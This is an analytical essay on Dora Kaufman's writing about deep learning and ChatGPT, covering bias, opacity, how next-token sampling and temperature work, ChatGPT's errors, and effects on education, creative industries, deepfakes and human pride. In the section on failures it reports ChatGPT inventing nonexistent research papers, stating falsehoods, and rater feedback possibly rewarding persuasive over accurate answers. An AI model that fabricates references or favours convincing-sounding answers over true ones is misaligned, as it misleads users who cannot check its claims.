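# Dora Kaufman on ChatGPT and generative AI

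## Kaufman's account of deep learning before ChatGPT

Dora Kaufman is a professor at the Pontifical Catholic University of São Paulo (PUC-SP) who studies the social and ethical effects of artificial intelligence. She teaches in PUC-SP's Technologies of Intelligence and Digital Design programme, holds a doctorate in digital media from the University of São Paulo, and writes a column for the business magazine Época Negócios. According to her Wilson Center biography, she has also contributed to Globo and Valor Econômico. Her books include *A inteligência artificial irá suplantar a inteligência humana?* (Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Human Intelligence?, 2019) and *Desmistificando a inteligência artificial* (Demystifying Artificial Intelligence, 2022).

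OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It runs on a large language model, a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Kaufman had been writing about neural networks since at least 2018. Her early examples were systems that recognise faces, screen job applicants and choose advertisements, and much of what she later wrote about ChatGPT builds on this earlier work.

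### How a deep network learns

A conventional program follows rules that a programmer wrote in advance. This fails for a task like recognising faces, because people do it easily but cannot explain how, so nobody can write the rules down. Machine learning replaces the rules with examples. Cozman and Kaufman (2022), in *Viés no aprendizado de máquina em sistemas de inteligência artificial*, use the definition of the computer scientist Tom Mitchell: a program learns from experience E, for a class of tasks T and a performance measure P, if its performance on T, measured by P, improves with E. (Fabio Cozman, her co-author, directs an AI research centre at the University of São Paulo.)

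Deep learning is machine learning with many-layered artificial neural networks, which extract statistical patterns from data. To train a network to tell dogs from cats, developers show it many photographs labeled "dog" or "cat". Each photograph enters as a list of pixel values (x₁, x₂, x₃, …). The network multiplies each value by an adjustable number called a weight and adds up the results (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …). At first the weights are arbitrary, so the answers are too. A procedure called backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams described in *Nature* in 1986, then works backwards from each error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed.

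A deep network repeats this sum many times, with a simple non-linear step in between, and each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input. Kaufman (2018), in *Deep learning*, put the usual depth at 10 to 30 layers and mentioned a Microsoft image network with 152. The first layer responds to edges and corners, the middle layers to shapes, and the last layers to whole objects. She added that such machines are inspired by the brain but do not reproduce it, because scientists still understand the brain rather poorly.

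Deep learning won wide acceptance in 2012, when a network called AlexNet cut the error rate in an image-recognition contest from 26.1% to 15.3%. Later winners brought it down to 3.6%, about the human rate. Kaufman attributes this progress to larger datasets, faster computers and better algorithms.

The network finds correlations in its data. Kaufman said explicitly in 2018 that the aim is to predict, without considering causes. One of her examples was Google Flu Trends, which estimated the spread of influenza from how often people searched for certain terms. The service turned out less well than her article suggests. Its estimates were far above the official figures in the 2012–13 season, and Google stopped publishing them in 2015. A correlation between searching and being ill holds only while people keep searching for the same reasons.

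Networks also pick up correlations that people miss. Santaella and Kaufman (2024) make this point in *A inteligência artificial generativa como quarta ferida narcísica do humano*, citing Kaufman's column of 19 August 2022 on the natural language of humans and the mathematical language of machines. People tend to consider only the strongest correlations, but many weak ones together can change a model's accuracy considerably. Using thousands of weak correlations improves a forecast's accuracy but makes it impossible to explain briefly.

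### Where the bias comes from

Kaufman's 2018 article opens with Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard professor and former chief technologist of the US Federal Trade Commission. A colleague told Sweeney that Google's advertising system was showing her name next to ads that hinted at an arrest record. She searched for another colleague, Adam Tanner, and got an ad from the same company with no such hint. Sweeney then tested names that Americans associate with one race or another, and found that a stereotypically Black name was 25% more likely to bring up an arrest-record ad.

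Kaufman took this as a clear case of a search system reproducing society's racial prejudice. Sweeney was more cautious in her own paper, and left open whether the advertiser, Google or users' clicks had produced the pattern. The case is also a doubtful example of deep learning. The 2018 article uses the term for nearly everything that learns from data, including Amazon's recommendations. Yet by the article's own account, Amazon had been matching products to one another since 1998, long before deep networks gave good results.

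Her later explanation of bias is more exact. Cozman and Kaufman object to blaming bias entirely on data. Developers can introduce bias before they collect any data, when they choose which attributes the model will consider, and the people who label the examples can introduce more. The data themselves can also be flawed in two ways.

Datasets may misrepresent the population. Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public set of news photographs from 2007, contained 530 pictures of George W. Bush, more than twice as many as it had of all dark-skinned women combined. Such imbalances affect error rates. When Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested a Microsoft system that classified faces by gender, it made no errors on light-skinned men but misclassified 20.8% of dark-skinned women.

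The data may also represent the world accurately, including its prejudices. Amazon introduced an automated system for screening job applicants in 2014 and discovered a year later that it favoured men. The company had trained it on ten years of CVs, which reflected the male dominance of the technology industry. Amazon dropped the system in early 2017.

The two problems need different remedies. In an interview with Kaufman for TECCOGS (2018), a PUC-SP journal whose AI issue she edited, the New York University computer scientist Davi Geiger described bias as a form of ignorance. He said that a face-recognition system will recognise the kinds of people missing from its training data once it is retrained with images of them. That would help with the photographs but would have done little for Amazon, whose system would have learned the same patterns from ten more years of similar CVs.

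### Opacity and the trouble with principles

Anyone with access to a network can print out its weights, but these numbers don't explain its outputs. Cozman and Kaufman trace the problem to the hidden layers. Each layer is supposed to hold more abstract concepts than the one before, but nobody knows what the layers really represent. Explainability, the degree to which people can find out why a system gave a particular output, is therefore low. Kaufman (2021), in *Inteligência Artificial e os desafios éticos*, also cites the French mathematician Cédric Villani on the trade-off between precision and transparency.

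Geiger was less worried. He told Kaufman that nobody knows exactly what people learn either, so we test them, and we can test machines too. Machines even have advantages, since their software can stay the same from one day to the next and engineers can copy and modify it. He seems right about reliability. But a rejected loan applicant wants to know why the system turned her down, and testing only measures how often it makes mistakes.

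In the 2021 paper, Kaufman mainly criticises the wave of ethical guidelines that followed the Asilomar principles, 23 statements from a 2017 conference organised by the Future of Life Institute. She objects on practical grounds that justice and dignity mean different things in different places, and that no one knows how to express them in the mathematical terms a developer would need. Even if a system satisfied the principles at launch, new data could later make it violate them, so someone would have to monitor it continuously, which she considered practically unfeasible. Regulators also know less about the models than the developers do.

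Kaufman also examines more concrete proposals, such as the call by Villani and the philosopher Luciano Floridi for specialists to audit AI systems. She sees the appeal but adds her own objections to those Floridi and a co-author had already listed. Auditors would have to repeat their work whenever a system is retrained on new data, and trade secrecy protects most algorithms. AI development is also fast and scattered, so a regulator cannot simply copy the regime for the pharmaceutical industry, which has few producers to watch.

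The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh suggests demanding explanations from people rather than machines. In his view, a doctor who relies on an AI system owes the patient reasons, and needs tools transparent enough to make giving them possible. Kaufman replies that this does not solve the problem, because the doctor cannot follow how the network reached its result either.

The paper explains the problems better than it explains how to solve them. Its closing recommendations are multidisciplinary teams, users who understand how the technology works, and "ethics by design", which means training developers to consider ethical effects while they build. Kaufman says that bringing the humanities and the technical disciplines together at universities is slow. Her most usable conclusion is that a system's forecast should inform a human expert, who makes the final decision. She also points out that a bad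 film recommendation does much less harm than a bad medical one, and general principles are of little help in telling the two apart.

### The limits she ascribed to deep learning

The 2022 book returns to these themes in short chapters. One is titled "Are machines intelligent?" In another, Kaufman treats interpretability and trust as interdependent, and in a third she warns that a training database is not a sausage, because the quality of the "ingredients" is critical. She answers the question about intelligence in the title of a later chapter, which says that artificial intelligence "is not intelligent, it is pure statistics".

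The 2021 paper lists data, hardware, opacity and bias together as limitations of the technique. The others below come from elsewhere in her writing.

1. Deep learning needs abundant data. Cozman and Kaufman add that the quality of the results depends on the quantity, and the sausage chapter makes the case for the quality of the data as well.
2. It needs hardware with great processing capacity, according to the 2021 paper.
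3. It is opaque. The 2021 paper puts this down to layers of increasingly abstract representations, and to more variables than a person can follow.
4. Its results can be biased, through the data or through developers' decisions. The Sweeney case raises the problem in 2018, and the 2021 and 2022 articles explain it.
5. Its outputs are uncertain. The 2021 paper notes that a statistical model of probability yields knowledge that is likely but never certain.
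6. It finds correlations and does not identify causes (the 2018 article).
7. It performs specific tasks. "Strong" AI, with general abilities, was "still fiction" in the 2018 article.
8. It has no reference points for radical innovation, because new ideas are not contained in existing data. Kaufman reports this in her second article for TECCOGS, following Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Thomas Ramge, who were writing about companies.
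9. It does not understand what it processes. The "pure statistics" chapter title points this way, but the explicit argument came later, in her essay for SSIR Brasil's *Futuros possíveis* (2025), a special issue on AI: algorithms identify statistical patterns and have no means of knowing what the patterns mean.

### Predictive and generative AI

After ChatGPT appeared, Kaufman divided the field into predictive and generative AI. She and Lucia Santaella, a semiotician and colleague at PUC-SP, define predictive AI as finding patterns in data to make forecasts in a specific task, such as judging whether a tumour in a scan is malignant. Generative AI uses data to produce more data, in the form of new text, images, sound, video or code. The names can mislead a little, since a language model also works by prediction, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but the two kinds differ in what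 they produce.

Predictive and generative AI both rest on deep neural networks, so most of the list should carry over. Kaufman, Junquilho and Reis (2023), in *Externalidades negativas da inteligência artificial*, a law-journal article on AI and human rights, treat deep learning as a single statistical technique with predictive and generative categories, and attribute uncertainty, bias and opacity to the technique itself. Bias is probably harder to measure in generative AI, because an essay has no single correct version to check against, whereas an auditor can count how often a face classifier misclassifies dark-skinned women.

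The need for data and computing power also carries over to generative AI, and seems to grow. Santaella and Kaufman expect the cost to restrict the technology to a few companies; in the survey they draw on, only six organisations were behind the most popular models. In her 2025 essay, Kaufman applies the points about correlation and the lack of understanding directly to the networks behind ChatGPT and its rivals.

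Two of the limits look weaker. Confinement to a specific task describes a tumour classifier well, but not a chatbot that uses the same network to draft letters, answer questions and write code. Kaufman put this limit more loosely in 2025, writing that current systems are restricted to purposes their developers define. The claim about new ideas was already doubtful when she reported it in 2018. In her 2025 essay, she recalls that AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, won with moves that no human player had ever made.

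## Her 2023 verdict on ChatGPT's abilities and errors

On 6 January 2023, five weeks after ChatGPT's release, Kaufman published a column in Época Negócios titled "As limitações da sensação tecnológica de 2023: o ChatGPT" (The Limitations of the Technological Sensation of 2023: ChatGPT). That April, she and Lucia Santaella submitted their essay on generative AI to the journal MATRIZes. In its English version, *Generative artificial intelligence as humans’ fourth narcissistic wound* (2024), they cite the column to support the view that precision is a problem generative models have yet to overcome. The details of her verdict below come from the technical half of that essay, not from the column.

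Kaufman also doubted that ChatGPT was much of a breakthrough. In March 2023 she told the science magazine behind Pesquisa FAPESP's *O universo expandido da inteligência artificial* that it was not revolutionary. The public saw it that way, she said, possibly because it offered an interactive solution that was new to them. (The magazine's English translation, *ChatGPT ushers in a new era in human-computer interaction* (2023), prints the remark without her name.)

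Kaufman was largely right about the technique. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, an improved version of a model that OpenAI had launched in 2020 and opened to a small group of testers. From November 2022, anyone could use ChatGPT for free in a chat window, and more than 100 million people did so within two months. One could call that a revolution in access, but Kaufman seems to have been referring to the method.

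### How ChatGPT picks the next word

Santaella and Kaufman take their account of text generation from the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram. In Wolfram's *What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?* (2023), ChatGPT is a program that keeps producing a "reasonable continuation" of whatever text it has so far. It works in a loop:

1. The model takes in the text so far, including the user's question.
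2. It computes a probability for each token that could come next.
3. The program picks one token and adds it to the text.
4. The loop starts again with the longer text, until the answer is complete.

Suppose the text is "The capital of Brazil is" and the only possible next tokens are "Brasília", with a probability of 0.6, "Rio", with 0.3, and "São", with 0.1. (These numbers are invented, and a current model would give "Brasília" a much higher probability.) A program that always takes the most probable token will write "Brasília" every time. A program that samples picks a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so in ten runs it will write "Brasília" about six times, "Rio" three times and "São" once. If it picks "Rio", the text becomes "The capital of Brazil is Rio", and the most likely continuation is "de Janeiro". That sentence is fluent but false, because Brasília replaced Rio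 as the capital in 1960.

A setting called temperature changes the probabilities before the draw. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, then divides the results by their sum so that they add up to 1. At T = 0.5, it squares the three probabilities to get 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, then divides them by their sum, 0.46, to get 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02.

| Temperature | "Brasília" | "Rio" | "São" |
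|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

(Rounded to two decimal places.)

A low temperature seems the obvious choice for a question with one right answer, but Wolfram was writing about essays, where many different words would do. He reports that always choosing the most probable word typically gives a "flat" essay that sometimes repeats itself word for word. He says a temperature of 0.8 seems to work best, though no theory explains why.

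Santaella and Kaufman get this step backwards. They write that the chatbot produces flat texts because it chooses the top-ranked token, but they cite Wolfram, who argues that sampling avoids flatness. They then add, correctly, that the same command will probably give a different essay each time because of randomness. That could not happen if the program always took the top token. With sampling, different essays are almost certain. If the top token has a probability of 0.6 at every step, only about 0.6% of runs will pick it ten times in a row.

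They also equate a token's rank with its "parameter", which they describe as a weight that the token receives in training. Parameters are the weights of the whole network, and Wolfram puts their number at 175 billion. The network uses them to calculate new probabilities for each text. For example, "Rio" may get a probability of 0.3 after "The capital of Brazil is" and almost zero after "The capital of France is".

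Their conclusion doesn't depend on these details. They attribute some of ChatGPT's errors to the uncertainty that Kaufman had already ascribed to deep learning, and the example supports this, since sampling alone can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. But lowering the temperature would not make the system accurate. If most of its training texts repeat a mistake, the most probable next token will repeat it too.

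### Where the probabilities come from

According to Santaella and Kaufman, the model accesses billions of pages of human writing and then estimates which word fits best. More accurately, it learned from those pages beforehand and does not look them up when it answers. Counting words in them would not be enough either. Wolfram calculates that 40,000 common English words can form 1.6 billion pairs and 60 trillion sequences of three, while a crawl of the web might contain a few hundred billion words. Most longer sequences have never appeared anywhere, so the model has to estimate how likely they are without having seen them.

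ChatGPT does this with a Transformer, a type of network that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced at Google in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Santaella and Kaufman write that the Transformer is distinguished by being "trained in dialogues". Their source is *Transformer* (2017), a blog post by Uszkoreit, one of the network's inventors, but he does not mention dialogue. He describes a translation system whose novelty is a mechanism called attention.

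Uszkoreit's example is the sentence "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river." Earlier recurrent networks read one word at a time, so they had to process every word between "bank" and "river" before they could determine which meaning of "bank" applied. A Transformer compares "bank" with all the other words at once. Each comparison produces a score, which the network uses as a weight when it averages the words' numerical representations. If "river" scores high, the new representation of "bank" moves closer to the meaning "riverbank". The network repeats this step several times. Because computers can make the comparisons in parallel, training was up to ten times faster, and the translations into German and French were also better.

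The essay's description of the Transformer fits LaMDA, Google's conversational model, much better. In its post *LaMDA*, Google wrote that the model, "unlike most other language models", had learned from dialogue, and mentioned the nuances of open-ended conversation and responses that make sense. Santaella and Kaufman describe the Transformer in very similar terms, and may have confused the two. OpenAI did train ChatGPT on conversations, but only after the underlying model had learned from general text. If anything, the correction helps Kaufman's case in Pesquisa FAPESP, because it means that the conversational form was added to an existing architecture.

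### The evidence of failure

Some of the essay's evidence concerns GPT-3, ChatGPT's predecessor. Floridi and Chiriatti (2020), in *GPT‑3*, put three kinds of question to it.

In the mathematical test, GPT-3 solved x + 4 = 10 correctly, but for x + 40000 = 100000 it gave 50000 instead of 60000. To test its grasp of meaning, they asked how many feet fit in a shoe, and it replied with irrelevant bits of language. They chose this question because answering it takes some understanding of what shoes are for, whereas no one can tell from a sum or the name of a capital who or what supplied the answer. In the ethical test, they asked what it thought about Black people, and it produced racist comments.

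Santaella and Kaufman report that GPT-3 reproduced gender and ethnic prejudices. Floridi and Chiriatti actually said they had not tested for gender bias, though they expected similar results.

This is weak evidence for a general verdict, because the published examples are few and a model that samples its answers may respond differently the next time. Blunt, in *Imitating Imitation*, objected that all three tests had significant flaws. The equations seem the most informative. Anyone who can solve the small one can solve the large one the same way, so the error suggests that GPT-3 had learned familiar sums without learning the rule behind them.

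The evidence about ChatGPT itself comes from a debate that Montreal.AI, a Canadian AI organisation, held online on 23 December 2022. Santaella and Kaufman write that participants pointed out serious errors in simple logical problems, along with false and inconsistent statements. These showed, in their account, that four aspects of human cognition were missing:

- Abstraction is the ability to work with a general rule apart from particular examples. GPT-3's trouble with the larger equation is a failure of this kind.
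- Reasoning means drawing conclusions from what one knows.
- Compositionality is the ability to understand a whole through its parts and how they fit together. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words but report different events.
- Factuality, as Santaella and Kaufman explain it, concerns new information. The model cannot add facts one by one and has to go through training again.

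The list was less of a joint finding than they suggest. It came from Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who co-organised the debate and had criticised deep learning for years. In *An epic AI Debate*, Marcus presents the four abilities as his own concern and says the speakers "are all worried about different things". The linguist Noam Chomsky, for example, asked whether we would ever learn anything about the human mind from current AI. Stevenson (2023) reported for City, University of London that the theme of the evening was artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine with a humanlike range of reasoning capacities. That is a much higher standard than most people would apply to a writing tool.

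Marcus was also a little more careful in his wording. He wrote on his slides that current AI "still struggles" with abstraction and compositionality, which leaves room for partial success. Santaella and Kaufman described these abilities as absent.

Their point about retraining was accurate for ChatGPT at its launch, when its knowledge stopped in 2021, but it was incomplete by the time they submitted the essay. Pesquisa FAPESP reported that in February 2023 Microsoft's search engine Bing began to run on a language model developed with OpenAI. Such a system searches the web and adds what it finds to the text that the model continues. The model's weights do not change, so it doesn't retain the new fact, but the user still gets an up-to-date answer. That answer can still be wrong if the page is wrong or the model misreports it.

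### Why fluent answers mislead

Santaella and Kaufman warn that people take ChatGPT's answers as accurate and true because they seem consistent. The grammar is almost perfect and each sentence follows smoothly from the last, so the usual signs of a careless source are missing. Only a specialist can judge the content, and for everyone else, they write, the texts are "riskily convincing". OpenAI had warned that ChatGPT might occasionally give incorrect information.

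Pesquisa FAPESP printed some examples of ChatGPT's errors. ChatGPT replied that Brazil had never had a female president, although Dilma Rousseff held the office from 2011 to 2016. It also wrote that the physician Oswaldo Cruz, who died in 1917, had won a Nobel Prize in 2008, and it credited the actress Fernanda Montenegro with an Oscar that she did not win.

Most Brazilians would notice at least one of these errors. Marcelo Finger, a computer scientist at the University of São Paulo, found a less obvious kind. He asked ChatGPT for studies on detecting diseases from patients' voices, a subject he works on. It listed papers with authors, years and journals, but none of them existed. According to Finger, ChatGPT had learned only to produce texts that resemble other texts. References are easy for such a system to imitate because they all look much alike.

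Santaella and Kaufman go further and claim that these models "are built to persuade", having learned to convince people that they converse like humans. This is too strong as a description of the training, most of which consists of predicting the next token, with no audience to persuade. But OpenAI also used people's ratings of answers to adjust ChatGPT, and a rater who can't check an answer may well prefer the one that sounds better. This can favour persuasive answers even if nobody intends it.

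### The verdict in 2026

In early 2023, few experts would have disputed the claim that ChatGPT could not reason. Finger made the same claim in Pesquisa FAPESP. The claim is no longer defensible for current models.

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample to a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes it as simple to explain and mathematically deep. More results followed that summer. Zvi lists several in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* and quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown, who said that the company had tried other major problems without success. The computer scientist Henry Yuen had spent a couple of years as a graduate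 student working on one of the solved problems, which concerned quantum games. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026), he greeted the news with "Wow" and "a complicated mix of feelings".

Zvi's list also includes Ehrhart's volume conjecture, which concerns the largest possible volume of a convex body whose centre of mass is the only point inside it with whole-number coordinates. The model also proved that finding the point of a regular grid closest to a given position is computationally hard, even if a fairly rough approximation is enough. It resolved three more of Erdős's problems as well.

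One could reply that a system may produce a valid proof without understanding it. Floridi and Chiriatti made a similar argument in 2020. In their view, failing a test disqualifies a machine from being intelligent, but passing does not qualify it, because what matters is how it gets the result. Solving more problems can't refute that position. Santaella and Kaufman can rely on it less, because they inferred the lack of reasoning from errors in simple logical problems. If bad answers count as evidence that a system can't reason, then correct proofs of open problems must count as evidence that it can.

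Next-token prediction did not turn out to be the obstacle either. Language models still produce text token by token, but developers now train them to write out long chains of intermediate steps and reward the chains that end in correct answers.

Her complaint about precision has held up much better. In a test called First Proof, mathematicians took ten lemmas (intermediate steps toward larger theorems) from papers they had not yet released and gave AI companies a week to prove them. OpenAI's model answered all ten, but only five of its proofs appeared to be correct. Google DeepMind's agent seemed to get six right, though experts disagreed about one.

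These were research problems, so the scores are weak evidence of how often a chatbot goes wrong on everyday questions, and newer models would probably do better. But a system that can prove new results can evidently also produce wrong proofs.

Even rare mistakes cause trouble. If a system is right, say, 97% of the time, a person who asks it ten questions has about a one in four chance of getting at least one wrong answer, which will probably be as well written as the correct ones. Mathematicians can check a proof step by step, but someone asking about a medicine or a tax rule has no equivalent way to check the answer, and has less reason to look for a mistake after a long run of correct answers.

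## Her view of the effects on education, media and human self-regard

ChatGPT caused trouble for teachers even when its answers were right, because they could no longer assume that students had written their own work. Some American schools banned it, as did Sciences Po in Paris, and other universities moved towards oral exams and work in class. Pesquisa FAPESP reported that, as of March 2023, Brazilian universities had not yet issued any guidelines. Its report ended with Kaufman's comment that new technologies appear from time to time and force us to review how we behave, work and teach, and that "it will not be different with ChatGPT."

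### How teaching has to change

Kaufman did not propose a new method in the magazine. She mentioned that OpenAI had released a program for detecting AI-written text that January. The program was too inaccurate to let teachers carry on as before. By OpenAI's figures, it identified 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. If a chatbot had written 20 out of 100 essays, the program would have flagged about five of them, along with about seven of the 80 written by students. OpenAI withdrew it in July 2023.

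In May 2023 Kaufman returned to the subject on Conexão Bett, an education fair's talk show. According to Bett Brasil's *ChatGPT* (2023), she discussed the tool's impact on teaching and learning and its prospects in education.

The Brazilian researchers Rodrigues and Rodrigues (2023) also draw on her 2022 book. In *A inteligência artificial na educação*, they combine it with Santaella's work to ask whether ChatGPT is a threat to universities or a challenge. They take up Kaufman's idea that AI should be a partner to human professionals in making decisions. Under this approach, students would ask ChatGPT clear questions, choose among its suggestions and look for scientific references themselves. Teachers and students could also write texts that include passages by ChatGPT, then try to identify them. They worked from the literature and did not try this in a classroom, so they leave the question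 of what students would gain to later research.

Other researchers have since tested how AI affects learning. In Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), Walker, Fesler and colleagues found only 52 papers with strong evidence of cause and effect in a repository of 1,686. AI seemed more likely to help students learn when they used it to understand new material than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

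In one of the 52 studies, Brazilian undergraduates who used AI finished a presentation faster but did worse on a surprise test of the concepts. Another looked at an American maths platform, where students could easily paste a text problem into a chatbot but would have had more trouble entering a graph. After ChatGPT's release, they spent less time practising the text problems than the graph problems. They also did worse on text problems in supervised tests, where cheating was harder.

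The maths study supports Kaufman's remark best, because no teacher had introduced AI into the course. Students seem to have changed how they practised on their own initiative, and exercises taught them less than they used to.

It is much less clear what should replace the old methods. American college students who used general-purpose chatbots to study unfamiliar material did better on later tests without AI, but several other studies found no benefit over ordinary materials. In the American studies that found lasting gains, the follow-up tests came three days to a week later. Walker and colleagues also report that students using AI often enjoy learning more but don't learn more, so teachers can't rely on enthusiasm as a sign of learning.

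Most Brazilian schools have responded to AI by not letting pupils use it in educational activities. Cetic.br's *Escolas, por permissão para que os alunos utilizem inteligência artificial*, part of the official 2025 survey of technology in schools, shows that 37% of primary and secondary schools allow this use, while 61% do not. Private schools are stricter, with 31% allowing it, compared with 47% of state-run schools.

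Many pupils were using it anyway. In Cetic.br's *TIC Educação 2024* survey, 70% of upper-secondary pupils used AI tools for school research. Only 32% had received guidance on AI from their teachers, according to O Popular's editorial on the survey, *Escola deve mediar a IA*. At least 38% therefore used the tools without guidance from teachers.

On 1 September 2026 the National Education Council approved guidelines that forbid children up to the fifth grade to use AI tools directly and without supervision. Confenen (2026), which represents private schools, reports that schools have 12 months to adapt but that the bans apply immediately. This restriction covers young children. For teenagers, who already use AI heavily, Kaufman's call to review teaching methods is more relevant than a ban.

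### Creative work and the companies behind the models

In their essay on the fourth narcissistic wound, Santaella and Kaufman expect generative AI to have a significant effect on the creative economy. Drawing on an article in the *Harvard Business Review*, they list four practical uses: automating articles and posts, improving the quality of content, producing it in more formats, and tailoring it to each user. Companies were already using a program called Jasper to write sales emails and advertisements.

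The claim about quality is hard to reconcile with their view that ChatGPT's texts are flat and "always very basic". They don't mention lower costs, although a company that can get an adequate blog post in seconds will probably care more about the cost than about how well the post is written.

They do not expect the tools to work alone. A user has to try several instructions, and then a person has to evaluate and edit the result. Their example is Jason Allen, who won a Colorado competition for digitally manipulated photography in 2022 with an image from the generator Midjourney. He needed more than 80 hours and 900 versions, and improved the picture with Photoshop and other AI tools.

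That works out at about five minutes per version, which is a lot of work for one picture. But Allen was trying to win a prize, and most commercial images don't need that much effort. If the first or second version is good enough for a blog post, a company may never hire a designer.

In September 2023 the US Copyright Office refused to register Allen's picture because he would not disclaim the parts that Midjourney had generated. Kaufman's interview with the advertising trade paper Meio & Mensagem on 27 October 2026 covers authorship, AI's impact on art and advertising, and the challenges for Brazilian culture. The full title of the interview, *Falas WW #64* (2026), translates as "Can Brazilian creativity challenge AI?"

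One such challenge is the amount of text available for training. ChatGPT was trained on an estimated 300 billion words, according to Pesquisa FAPESP. Researchers at the University of São Paulo assembled Carolina, a collection of Brazilian Portuguese texts for language research and model training, and its first version had about 653 million words. The comparison is rough, because ChatGPT's data also include Portuguese and Carolina contains only texts whose licence and origin are known. Still, a Brazilian university would struggle to match the big developers.

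The cost of development also explains why Santaella and Kaufman expect a few companies to dominate the market. Of the 21 models in a chart they reproduce, 11 came from Google and DeepMind, which belong to the same parent company.

They also report that there were about 450 generative AI start-ups. The two figures are compatible because a start-up can build its product on someone else's model, as Jasper did with OpenAI's, though it then depends on its supplier's prices and rules. Stable Diffusion, an image generator on the same chart, was an exception because anyone could download and run it. That weakens the developers' control over the market but also makes it harder for them to stop people from producing fakes.

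### Deepfakes

A deepfake is a realistic fake image, recording or video, usually of a real person. Santaella and Kaufman argue that making one used to take specialised skills, but generative AI lets people without those skills do it. They mention fake pictures of the Pope in a fashionable puffer coat, Donald Trump under arrest and King Charles in a Russian hat. The picture of the Pope supports their point particularly well, because a construction worker in Chicago made it with Midjourney.

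Their warning about fakes can hold even though Allen needed 80 hours to make his image. He had to satisfy a jury, while a fake only has to get past someone scrolling through a phone. The need for human editing may therefore protect some professional artists without slowing forgers much.

Santaella and Kaufman draw on the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce to explain why fakes work. Seeing something comes with a judgment about what we see, which we cannot immediately doubt. We start to doubt it only when something makes us suspicious. They conclude that fake news could grow far beyond the volume we are used to.

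Suspicion can also do damage. Once people know that anyone can fake a photograph, they have a reason to doubt genuine ones, and a politician can dismiss a real recording as a deepfake. Fernando Osório, a computer scientist at the University of São Paulo, raised a similar worry in Pesquisa FAPESP, predicting that we would be less certain whether what we read is real or false. In the same report, Marcelo Finger observed that programming a robot to write is easier and cheaper than checking whether a piece of information is true.

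### The fourth narcissistic wound

Santaella and Kaufman think ChatGPT caused an uproar because it hurt human pride. In their view, neither the risks nor the technology fully explains the reaction.

1. People love themselves. In an essay of 1917 for a general readership, Sigmund Freud argued that a child's love is at first directed entirely at itself. Later much of it goes to other people and things, but some always stays behind. He called this remainder narcissism and thought that humanity as a whole had it too.
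2. Science had wounded this self-love three times. Copernicus moved the Earth from the centre of the universe. Darwin showed that humans descend from other animals. Psychoanalysis then claimed that much of what happens in our minds is beyond our knowledge and control, which Freud thought was perhaps the most painful blow.
3. Each blow removed a false boundary. The psychologist Jerome Bruner proposed this reading in 1956: the Earth is continuous with the rest of the cosmos, humans with other animals, and the conscious mind with the unconscious.
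4. One boundary remained. In *The Fourth Discontinuity* (1993), the historian Bruce Mazlish argued that humans and machines are continuous as well, because our species developed through constant interaction with its tools. He expected that accepting this would hurt.
5. Some machines come closer to us than others. Santaella and Kaufman distinguish those that extend our muscles, such as factory machines, from those that extend our senses and minds. The second line runs from the camera through radio, television and the computer to ChatGPT.
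6. ChatGPT entered the most distinctively human territory. Image generators affect people who make images for a living, but everyone uses language. The wound is therefore wider and deeper.

The argument draws heavily on semiotics, Santaella's field, though she and Kaufman put forward the hypothesis together. It changes Freud's idea in an important way, because OpenAI released a product, whereas Copernicus and Darwin discovered things that had always been true. One can reply that ChatGPT also revealed that a statistical process can produce good prose, which would be a discovery about language and perhaps about us.

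Mazlish's view fits the argument less well. If machines are extensions of human beings, ChatGPT's fluency is partly our own achievement, and we might as well be proud of it. The wound in step 6 depends on people seeing the chatbot as a rival. Santaella and Kaufman would say that people see it that way because they have not accepted the continuity between humans and machines, but then the pain should fade once they accept it.

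The main evidence is the size of the public reaction, which has other possible explanations. ChatGPT was free and easy to use, people feared for their jobs, and the interactive format was new, as Kaufman had pointed out. Even the artists' protests the essay mentions were about companies using their work without permission, a complaint more about property and income than pride.

People have also taken to the technology very quickly. OpenAI's *Desbloqueando oportunidades econômicas para o Brasil* (2025) ranks Brazil among the top three countries for weekly ChatGPT use, with over 140 million messages a day, or about two for every three inhabitants. Use on this scale confirms that ChatGPT reaches far beyond professional writers. Such quick adoption doesn't look much like the resistance Freud described, though people can resent what a tool implies about them even if they use it every day.

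The hypothesis is difficult to refute because alarm counts as a sign of wounded pride and dismissal as a defence against it. Comparing occupations could help test it. If wounded pride matters, translators and novelists should react more strongly than accountants whose jobs are equally at risk. If both groups react alike, fear of losing work would be the simpler explanation.

### Simulation and intelligence

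Kaufman calls the applications of generative AI mere simulations, although they imitate human abilities convincingly. But she also sees flat denials that AI is intelligent as a defence of human pride. She objects that the people who make these denials do not explain what they mean by intelligence, a word with dozens of definitions.

Both positions can hold, depending on the ability. A program that imitates a chess player does play chess, but a flight simulator doesn't fly, and ChatGPT can write "I am sad" without being sad. A good enough imitation of intelligence is intelligence if the word means learning from examples and solving problems, but not if it requires common sense acquired by living in the world, which the essay says ChatGPT lacks.

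The essay is therefore consistent as long as it leaves the question of intelligence open. It comes close to answering that question when it calls the outputs "no more than" simulations, again without a definition. The charge of defensiveness doesn't settle the question, since a person may dislike the idea of intelligent machines and still judge a particular machine correctly.

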